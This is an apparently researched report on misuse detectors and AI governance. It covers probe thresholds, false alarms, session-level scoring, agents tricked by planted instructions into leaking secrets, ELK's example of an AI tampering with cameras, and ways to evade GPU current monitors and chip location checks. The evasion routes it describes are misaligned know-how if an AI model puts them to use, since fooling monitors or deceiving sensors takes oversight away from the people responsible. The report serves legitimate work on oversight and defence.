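Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds on a single probe. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, a language model reads the request and decides. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, runs a second check on every request with a high probe score. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the model alone, though the error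 bars are wide. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

These tests don't measure how many alarms in real use are correct. In October 2026, the cloud data company Snowflake reported results for a detector that looks for cyber misuse across an AI agent's whole sequence of actions. Its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own staff. They confirmed 21, listed 2 more as candidates, and left 26 waiting for more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work, such as troubleshooting and permission checks. The confirmed share is 3.4%, and would be only 8% even if every unresolved case proved real. Snowflake cautions that this isn't a measure of accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

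Snowflake's second post about its detector describes the gain from giving a second stage more information. A light model screens every sequence of actions, and a stronger model examines the flagged ones together with facts such as the person's role and permissions. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's defences, the detector initially found risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. The extra information removes false alarms that can't be ruled out from the actions alone. It could also hide misuse by a dishonest tester who stays within the authorised scope.

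### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The quantile rule assumes that the harmless sample represents the traffic the alarm will monitor. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates how large the sample has to be. Suppose the operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the sample's highest score, the most cautious choice the sample allows. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it, which can happen only if every case in the sample came from the lower-scoring 95%. With m independent cases, the chance of this is 0.95^m. That is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the operator needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

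For a false-alarm limit α and an accepted chance δ of having set the threshold too low, the minimum is:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The same formula gives 29 cases for a 10% limit and 2,995 for the 0.1% limit in the running example. An operator with fewer cases cannot set a threshold that carries this guarantee. One of Gao's four tests, which used an agent that operated business software through a browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. The alarm never went off, and Gao rightly does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

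A larger sample of harmless cases lets the operator choose a lower threshold and catch more misuse. With 100 cases and a 5% limit on false alarms, the simple quantile rule would set the threshold at about the fifth-highest score, but the true false-alarm rate would then exceed 5% about 44% of the time. Gao's procedure uses the second-highest score, which keeps that chance below 5%. The procedure limits false alarms only if later traffic resembles the sample, and it doesn't ensure that the alarm will catch any misuse.

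Both problems appeared in a test based on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent reads text containing planted malicious instructions. Gao's probes used the agent's activations after it had read the text to predict whether it would obey the instructions. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmless and harmful attempts, whereas the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. Two of the 100 harmless calibration cases scored at least as high as all 38. When Gao allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, two other monitors that used the activations had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of a rate as high as 18.7%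 would have been below 0.2%.

The test used one model and two fewer harmful cases than Gao had required in advance, so it can't show that probes generally fail. In two of his other tests, combining a probe with a text classifier did help. For example, one combination detected 64% of high-stakes requests at the threshold for a 5% limit, against 38% for the text classifier alone. Still, it missed 36% of them, and someone who saw only its AUROC of 0.957 would probably expect it to miss far fewer.

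Gao also proves a simple result, which he calls an information ceiling, about what a probe can know. A model computes its activations from the text it has read, by a fixed procedure. Two identical texts therefore give identical activations, and the activations can't contain any evidence of misuse that isn't already in the text. In mathematical terms, if O is everything the model has read, A the activations and Y the fact to be predicted, then A provides no information about Y once O is known:

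I(Y; A | O) = 0

An ideal reader of the text could thus do at least as well as any probe. Real readers are far from ideal, and a probe can find a pattern with much less data or computation than a text classifier would need. But the result is a reason not to treat a probe as a lie detector with access to a hidden intention. It is also a reason to be cautious about cascades, because if both stages process the same text, they have the same evidence.

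### Why a rate per call misleads about sessions

A false-alarm rate always refers to some unit, such as a message, a tool call or a whole session. If each tool call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten calls and a 64% chance in twenty, by the formula used earlier for several decoys. A classifier with a tolerable false-alarm rate on single replies may therefore raise too many false alarms when applied to an agent that makes dozens of calls.

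Raghav measured this effect in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026). In the experiment, one AI agent held a secret, such as a password for releasing software, and had instructions never to share it. Another agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds. The agent with the secret often refused and sometimes gave in later. Before each of its calls, a probe read its activations and predicted whether the call would reveal the secret.

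Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused throughout. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, even though leaks made up about 2% of all calls, a far higher share than most operators would face.

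Those results may be acceptable if a flag sends a single call to a reviewer, but not if it shuts down the agent, because 59% of the episodes in which the agent behaved correctly contained at least one flag. With a median of 23 calls per episode, independent false alarms would have affected about 69% of these episodes. The actual figure is lower because false alarms tended to occur in the same episodes.

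| Threshold | Leaking calls caught | Calls flagged in harmless episodes | Harmless episodes with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set per call | 82% | 5.5% | 59% |
| Set per episode | 21% | 0.1% | About 5% |

The stricter threshold reduces the interruptions but catches far fewer leaks. Counted by episode, it caught 10 of 38 leaks in time, or 26%. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so a real operator would probably get somewhat worse results. When he set it on the training episodes, it flagged 29% of harmless test episodes rather than the intended 5%.

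Adding a second check did not fix the problem with the stricter threshold. Raghav required both the probe and a text monitor reading the same conversation to flag a call before stopping the agent, and the best combination caught 9 leaks, against 10 for the probe alone. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same examples also ranked the calls nearly as well as the probe (an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.98), as one might expect from the information ceiling. Raghav suggests using a low threshold to send single calls for review and a high one to stop the agent, and giving the reviewer information that the probe lacks, such as the drafted reply.

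The probe had also learned mostly to predict that the agent was about to disclose the secret, which is slightly different from detecting misuse because the rules sometimes allowed disclosure. In new episodes where sharing the secret was allowed, the probe still flagged nearly every disclosure made just after the agent had read it. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because forbidden and permitted disclosures have similar scores.

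### When the traffic changes

A threshold goes out of date when harmless traffic changes. For example, users may begin to paste in whole books, or a new customer may bring thousands of security engineers. A probe can also go out of date if the developer retrains the model, because the activations change and the probe's learned weights may no longer fit them.

The detection rate can also fall sharply while the false-alarm rate looks normal. Kramár and colleagues tested detectors on kinds of attack that differed to varying degrees from the training data. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

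| Attacks | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that escalate over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that another model had rewritten | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe gave a false alarm on only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks. An operator who monitored only the number of alarms would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers largely solved this problem by designing probes that look for the most suspicious stretch of text instead of averaging over the whole prompt. However, they say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

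Adaptive attackers are a problem for any threshold because its detection rate is measured on particular attacks. Axelsson describes an evaluation of network intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen before. False-alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected that this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, which made false alarms too easy to avoid. An operator learns more from people who are paid to defeat the system than from replaying old attacks, so Anthropic's testing hours are useful evidence even though few vulnerabilities were found.

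The standard response to drift is to recalibrate by collecting recent harmless traffic and setting the threshold again. But if the operator instead adjusts the threshold each month so that 0.1% of all traffic raises an alarm, a wave of misuse will push the threshold up. Suppose misuse rises from 100 to 20,000 conversations in ten million. There will still be 10,000 alarms, so the system must miss at least half of the misuse, and the steady number of alarms will hide the increase. Axelsson mentions a related danger, that an attacker may teach a detector that learns what is normal by itself to treat the attack as normal. The operator therefore needs to check that the new calibration data are harmless, and to record how many alarms the old threshold would have raised.

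### When the harm is spread over many steps

Some misuse consists of steps that each look acceptable. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe as a whole although every message scores below the threshold, and calls this conversational risk accumulation. Lowering the threshold for single messages is a poor remedy, because the evidence of misuse is in the combination of messages, and the same messages occur in many harmless conversations.

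Session-level scoring therefore keeps a running record. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to detect gradual changes. It converts the risk score r of each turn to log-odds, Λ = log(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average κ for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total G that can't fall below zero:

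Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

The alarm goes off when G reaches a set level. Suppose the alarm level is 6 and harmless turns have average log-odds of −4, a risk score of about 2%. A turn with a score of 12% has log-odds of about −2, so it adds 2 to G. Three such turns in a row set off the alarm, although none of them would reach a 50% threshold on single turns. Random fluctuations can also build up in a long harmless conversation, so the operator has to calibrate the alarm level on complete conversations of realistic length.

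Keeping a record of the session can greatly improve detection in tests. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system for agents that use tools, compared the system's rules with and without a record that included which sensitive items the agent had already exposed, which permissions it had accumulated, and how often it had attempted something unsafe. The system caught none of 95 dangerous steps without the record and all 95 with it. With the record, it also raised no alarms in 25 harmless sessions, but that is so few that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. The sessions were also written for the test, and real ones are surely less tidy.

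A misuse detector can score well on a flawed test set without detecting misuse. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* examined 1,800 sessions from the existing CoSafe collection and found that every unsafe session had three user turns and every safe one had one. A program that only counted turns would have scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0.

An adversary can also spread the work over separate sessions, so that a record covering only one conversation doesn't show the whole pattern. *Magnet* (2026) compares this to the "low-and-slow" method of some network intruders, who move small amounts of data over a long period to stay below detection thresholds. To detect it, the operator has to link sessions by account, which requires keeping more information about every customer for longer. An adversary can still divide the work among several accounts. Also, as the record covers more activity,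 more harmless users will have something suspicious in it.

### Tired reviewers and missed cases

At five minutes each, the 10,095 alarms in the base-rate example would take a reviewer about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent on innocent conversations. With the second stage, the remaining 190 alarms would take about 16 hours. As with tripwires, too many false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop examining alarms properly. The chance that a real alarm leads to a response then falls, even though the detection rate in the laboratory stays the same.

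Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms the operators of intrusion detectors would tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships led him to think that if half of all alarms were false, most operators would already have stopped trusting the device. If he is right, even the cascade with 47% precision is barely good enough, and few people could stay attentive for long doing the work of Snowflake's reviewers, who cleared 92% of the sessions they examined. Snowflake names alert fatigue as a reason for keeping false alarms low. Its production system processes about 18,000 sequences of agent actions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36, which a small team can review with some care.

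The developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. An automatic refusal needs no reviewer, and an innocent user loses only one reply, so the developer can set a lower threshold for refusing than for suspending an account. Anthropic's cascade relies mainly on automatic refusals. But a determined user can try again after a refusal, so someone still has to review accounts with repeated refusals.

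Reviewers who see only alarms never learn what the classifier missed. Auditing a random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal these misses, but it works well only when misuse is fairly common. In the base-rate example, the classifier misses five cases among almost ten million unflagged conversations, so an audit of 10,000 of them would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Even if the classifier missed all 100 cases, the same audit would have less than a 10% chance of finding any.

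The developer can improve its chances of finding missed misuse by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, or by sending known examples of misuse through the system to check that they still raise alarms. At a smaller scale, it may be able to review everything. When Snowflake ran its detector on about 12,000 sequences of actions by its engineers' agents, three language models independently reviewed every sequence, including those the detector considered harmless, and people reviewed the ones on which the models disagreed. The detector had flagged three users. Two were doing software development that resembled scanning a network, and the third was a real case in which an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared workspace. If all three models had misjudged a sequence in the same way, no person would have reviewed it.

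## Physical sensors: power, location and what a reading shows

A user can reword a request more easily than an operator can change how much electricity a chip needs. Inspectors therefore have reason to take physical measurements, such as the current a GPU draws or the time a signal takes to reach it. But these measurements are only indirect evidence of what inspectors want to know, and different facts can produce the same reading.

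### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, illustrated the problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI controls the SmartVault, a sensor-filled building that protects a diamond. According to passages quoted in *Can ELK be brute forced*, one model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planning program chooses a sequence whose predicted pictures look good to people.

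Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the cameras so that the picture stays the same. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds a case in which someone replaces the diamond with a fake. A planner that compares only pictures has no basis for ranking the sequences that protect the diamond above the others.

The prediction model may still contain information that someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC asks how to train the model to report it. People can label training examples only when they can tell what happened. In those cases, a model that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what people would conclude from the cameras, so training rewards both equally. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that the earlier readings may have contained signs of the coming theft that the prediction model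 recognised but people don't know to look for.

### What more sensors add

The obvious remedy is to add sensors, such as a scale under the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two hopes behind several suggested solutions. One is that if the AI tampers with one sensor, people might notice with the help of another sensor or an experiment, which an AI could help them design. The other is that covert tampering resembles tampering that people can see.

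More sensors help if deceiving each one takes separate work. Suppose a thief has a chance q of deceiving any single sensor, independently of the others. The thief also has a chance c of finding one place from which to deceive them all, such as a shared recorder. Then:

P(all n sensors deceived) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With q at 20% and c at 5%, the thief succeeds 24% of the time against one sensor, about 5.8% against three, and still 5% against ten. After the first few sensors, the owner would do better to give one of them its own wiring and recorder than to buy more.

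*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* discusses a hold-out sensor, whose data the people training the AI set aside. This works best when the sensor measures something different from what the other sensors measure, and faking it takes different work. A scale therefore adds more than a fifth camera in the same room would. The scale can still fail if the thief learns about it and leaves an equal weight on it.

Adding more sensors can't completely close the gap between the readings and what is actually happening, because people still have only readings to go by. This matters most if the adversary is much more capable than the people who chose the sensors. For a smuggler or a cheating data-centre operator with a limited budget, making deception expensive may be enough.

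### Checking declared work by its current

An agreement on AI might let an operator run a model for customers but forbid training new ones. The operator would declare its work, and an inspector would have to check that the GPU does nothing else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current supplied to a GPU can reveal undeclared work. A probe on the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. Kimpson assumes that the operator controls the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe or rewrite its measurements.

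The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts and writing replies. Reading and writing use the GPU differently, because reading speed is limited by calculation and writing speed by memory. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of how the current fluctuated, ignoring its overall size. Kimpson then trained an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, on the declared work alone, so it needs no examples of forbidden training or of the tricks an operator might use to hide it. The method divides the data at random many times and gives a high score to any window that takes few divisions to separate from the rest.

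Kimpson set the threshold by the quantile rule, with a 5% target, on recordings of idling and writing from another day. When the system ran continuously, it raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows, each starting a second after the last, scored above the threshold.

Kimpson tried to disguise training in five ways, including alternating it with declared work, running both at once and making its timing irregular. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group. On the test day, it also flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was only generating replies and 0.1% of those in which it was idle. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with replies, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

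There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during that half-hour of writing, but it was so short that the true rate during writing could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, inspectors at a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each with its own probe, would face about 27,000 false alarms a day.

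A correct alarm shows only that the work differed from what was declared. Undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The monitor also flagged a run that did the training calculations but discarded every update to the model. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

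### How the current monitor goes blind

The detector depended heavily on the recordings used to train it and those used to set its threshold. The table shows the results when some declared work was missing from these recordings.

| Recordings used | Windows of simultaneous hidden training flagged | Episodes of alternating hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds to learn from; writing and idling to set the threshold | 100% | All 188 detected | One, while idle |
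| Writing only, for both | 100% | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 | Almost continuous while idle |
| Writing to learn from; writing and idling to set the threshold | 0% | All 188 missed | None |

In the second row, the constant alarms would soon show an inspector that something was missing. The failure in the third row is much worse. The detector had never learned what idling looks like, so it gave idling high scores. Including idling in the recordings used to set the threshold then raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, which was above the scores for hidden training. The resulting monitor raised even fewer alarms than the working one.

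An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training while the inspector records the windows used to set the threshold. A threshold set to flag 5% of those windows rises to the level of training once training makes up about 5% of them. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used for the threshold, detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. The inspector therefore has to control what the GPU does during the recording.

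An inspector can also test the monitor with work known to be training. The silent monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17% of that work, so this test would have exposed the fault. But after the 18 extra windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training and missed the hidden run entirely. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to detect as a cheat's would be.

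Even honest recordings go out of date. In an exploratory check, a detector based on about four minutes of recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The full set of recordings covered several days and gave much steadier results, but the best-hidden run stayed only slightly above the threshold. It never scored below 0.658, while the threshold was 0.629 and rose as high as 0.641 when the recordings were resampled.

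Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the disguised training did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also did not test a form of disguise that had reduced detection to 43% in an earlier study of classifiers trained on labelled examples. Readings from outside the GPU therefore look useful for checking a short, fixed list of declared work. It is unclear whether they would work for a busy commercial service, let alone against a determined government.

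### Locating a chip from signal delay

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. An official who could check the chips' location after delivery might notice that they had been moved.

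*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts location methods into asset-reported, topology-based and delay-based. A position that a chip reports itself, for example from GPS, is only as trustworthy as the chip and the signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that attackers can fake GPS signals and that the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. A network address may not show where a chip is either. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 GPUs at internet addresses associated with China. Lava cautioned that a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

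The delay-based method uses landmarks, which are servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time T. If the signal travels at speed v, it covers a total distance of v × T. Half of that is the most it can have travelled in one direction, so the distance d between chip and landmark satisfies:

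d ≤ v × T / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. It covers at most 4,000 km in a 20 ms round trip, so the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, this doesn't quite rule out the Chinese island of Hainan, whose southern tip is slightly less than 2,000 km away. A 15 ms round trip would put the chip within 1,500 km and rule out Hainan. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an inspector who can't exclude a radio link should allow 3,000 km for a 20 ms round trip.

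Network equipment, indirect cable routes and the chip's own calculations all add to the delay, so the true distance is usually well below the limit, and the limit can be too large to be useful. In a test from British Columbia described in *AI Compute Governance*, Amazon's servers responded several times faster than Microsoft's, and the distance calculated for Microsoft's reached across the Pacific. The landmark therefore has to be close to the permitted site and on a fast connection. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a report in *IEEE Spectrum*, compares the idea to Apple's Find My. Delay is much less precise, and may be enough to identify a country but not a particular building.

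The method's main strength is that a chip's owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the owner can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Beijing therefore can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, although a delayed reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur may not rule out Beijing. Placing a proxy beside the landmark doesn't help the owner, because the proxy still has to wait for the distant chip's signature. The electrical current monitor has no comparable protection, because an operator may be able to make forbidden work look permitted.

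This protection fails if someone copies the signing key, because a computer beside the landmark can then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

### What a location leaves open

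A chip in storage can't respond, so the method can't show whether it is in a warehouse in Malaysia or a container on its way to China. The last successful check shows only where the chip was at the time. The new owner of a smuggled chip can also keep it from responding after installation by blocking the landmark's requests.

Chips also often go silent for innocent reasons, such as a repair, a network fault or a company closing down. Suppose an inspector monitors 100,000 chips, and the 500 that smugglers have diverted all stop answering. If 2% of the others are also silent, that adds 1,990 innocent cases, so only about 20% of the silent chips have been diverted. Checking those 2,490 chips is still far more efficient than checking all 100,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that ping-based location is more cost-effective than physical inspection. It expects the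 best system to combine the two, with a small number of inspections.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its user. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes between checking where a chip ends up, who has access to it and what they do with it. A forbidden customer can rent a chip that never leaves its permitted data centre, and every delay measurement will still be correct. Separate US rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

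The research group UnemploymentLabs found statistical traces in the released weights of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 and other Chinese models that matched training on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the traces indicate the type of chip, but not where it was or how the developers got access to it, such as by smuggling or renting.

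### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect the diversion of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so the department could satisfy the law without measuring any delays. Rehman argues that audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who expects a visit can move equipment beforehand.

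Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved adding the bill to the annual defence legislation. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Supporters of location verification argue that the government can't enforce export controls on chips it has lost track of. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that the United States has no idea where its advanced chips go. The agency responsible has few staff to follow complicated supply chains. Location verification also looks cheap. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in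 total for the servers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

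Nvidia's own software is better evidence. TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional feature that estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that in early November, Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using it. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reported that on 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the software, which Nvidia said already covered more than 100,000 chips.

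This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show how well tracking catches smugglers. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips covered doesn't measure effectiveness, and that Nvidia hasn't specified how it will check locations during audits. The software supports the older Hopper chips but provides cryptographic proof of authenticity only for the two newer generations. It also depends on a program that customers install on their own servers. While installation was voluntary, customers with something to hide had a strong reason to avoid it.

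Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators can route pings through proxies or disable them. The proxy objection applies to network addresses but not to a signed reply with a strict time limit. Operators can indeed disable pings, so enforcement depends on someone investigating the chips that don't reply. Hoefer also argues that honest companies would bear most of the burden, and that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Delay measurements can't show whom a chip serves, so supporters of location tracking still need the customer checks that he recommends.

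Chinese regulators object to who would control the technology. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over what they called "serious security issues" with its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulators said American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Transformer reports that Nvidia fears losing foreign customers' trust, and that a tracking requirement might push some governments towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

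Supporters reply that measuring a delay requires neither a backdoor nor a way to switch the chip off. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker and says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder the chip, such as a kill switch. The regulators' worry about later additions also has some basis, since IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could eventually lock or slow chips remotely if they are found in restricted places. A Chinese buyer who measures only the chip's replies to a landmark can't tell whether the chip also has a hidden shutdown command.

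## Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-responsive hardware

A location check depends on a private key inside the chip, and the chip's owner can spend months trying to extract it. The owner of the sealed server has the same advantage over the developer. Both the inspector and the developer therefore need hardware that prevents whoever possesses it from extracting its secrets, or at least shows afterwards that someone tried.

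### Three separate properties

Interference with tamper-evident hardware leaves a mark that an inspector can find later. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult or expensive. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and acts on it, for example by erasing keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a device as tamper-resistant if breaking it costs more than some, but not all, relevant attackers can spend, and as tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break it. The same device may therefore count as tamper-proof when the only relevant attackers are burglars, but as tamper-resistant when they include an intelligence service.

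A device can have one of these properties without the others. The paper seal on the server's case provides evidence but no resistance. A steel case with a good lock may delay an intruder for hours, but someone who borrows the key can open and close it without leaving a trace. A thin plastic lid over a light sensor doesn't delay anyone, but opening it makes the server erase its cryptographic keys before the intruder can read them. The missing keys are some evidence of tampering, though a flat battery would also erase them.

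The property the developer needs depends on whether the hardware's owner minds getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from earlier work. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A seal can deter the first two kinds of attacker, but the third will cut it, so only tamper resistance or a tamper response protects the keys. Tamper evidence also does little to protect secrets that can be copied, such as model weights, because the developer can't take them back after finding signs of tampering.

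### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3. Federal agencies must follow it for the modules they operate, and NIST, the agency that publishes it, describes its four levels as increasing and qualitative. They cover 11 areas, of which physical security is one. Guides from two companies, Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, summarise what the levels add. In outline:

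| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts and at least one approved algorithm |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and access according to the operator's role |
| 3 | Access according to the operator's identity, a stronger case, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of a breach from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

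The physical requirements move from no special protection to tamper evidence, and then to tamper resistance and response. According to SecureW2, operators commonly use Level 3 modules for the keys of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. Level 4 modules are used almost exclusively in defence, intelligence and high-value finance.

A level shows which protections a laboratory checked, but not how much money an attacker would need to get past them. A buyer has to find out some other way whether a rival company or a foreign government could open the module.

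### Inside a responsive module

The manufacturer of a tamper-responsive module embeds a fine conductor in the enclosure, folded back and forth or woven into a mesh, and a circuit detects drilling or cutting as a change in the conductor's resistance or capacitance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists further sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. These cover attacks that leave the enclosure intact. For example, a brief disturbance in the supply voltage can make a processor skip a security check, and extreme cold can preserve the contents of some memory chips for a while after the power goes off.

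The usual response is zeroisation, the immediate erasure of secret keys. Erasing the weights themselves would take too long. A server that overwrites five gigabytes a second would need nearly seven minutes to destroy two terabytes of weights, but a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long and can be erased almost instantly. Once the key is gone, the thief can't decrypt the weights on the disk.

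The sensors also have to work when someone unplugs the server, so the module needs a battery or other backup power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping it powered even during shipment. A careful designer makes the module erase its keys before the battery runs out, since an intruder could otherwise wait until the sensors lose power. As a result, neglecting the battery also erases the keys, even if no one has attacked the module.

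IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, the mature example, are cards that fit inside a server, hold its most valuable keys and do the calculations that need them, so the keys never leave the card. Tech Monitor reported that the IBM 4758 was the first product to reach Level 4 of the original standard, FIPS 140-1. IBM claimed that the card erased its sensitive information when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive cold or heat. A successor, the 4769, reached Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, and NIST's *Certificate #4079* describes its hardware boundary as tamper-responding. NIST now lists that certificate as historical because the older standard has expired, so the listing is not evidence of a weakness in the card. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* lists the next model, the 4770, as an option for z16 servers.

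Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a Level 4 certificate, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them, though an older IBM coprocessor was broken. The current devices' good record is hard to interpret because their makers publish little about the defences, and an intelligence service that had broken into one would probably keep it secret.

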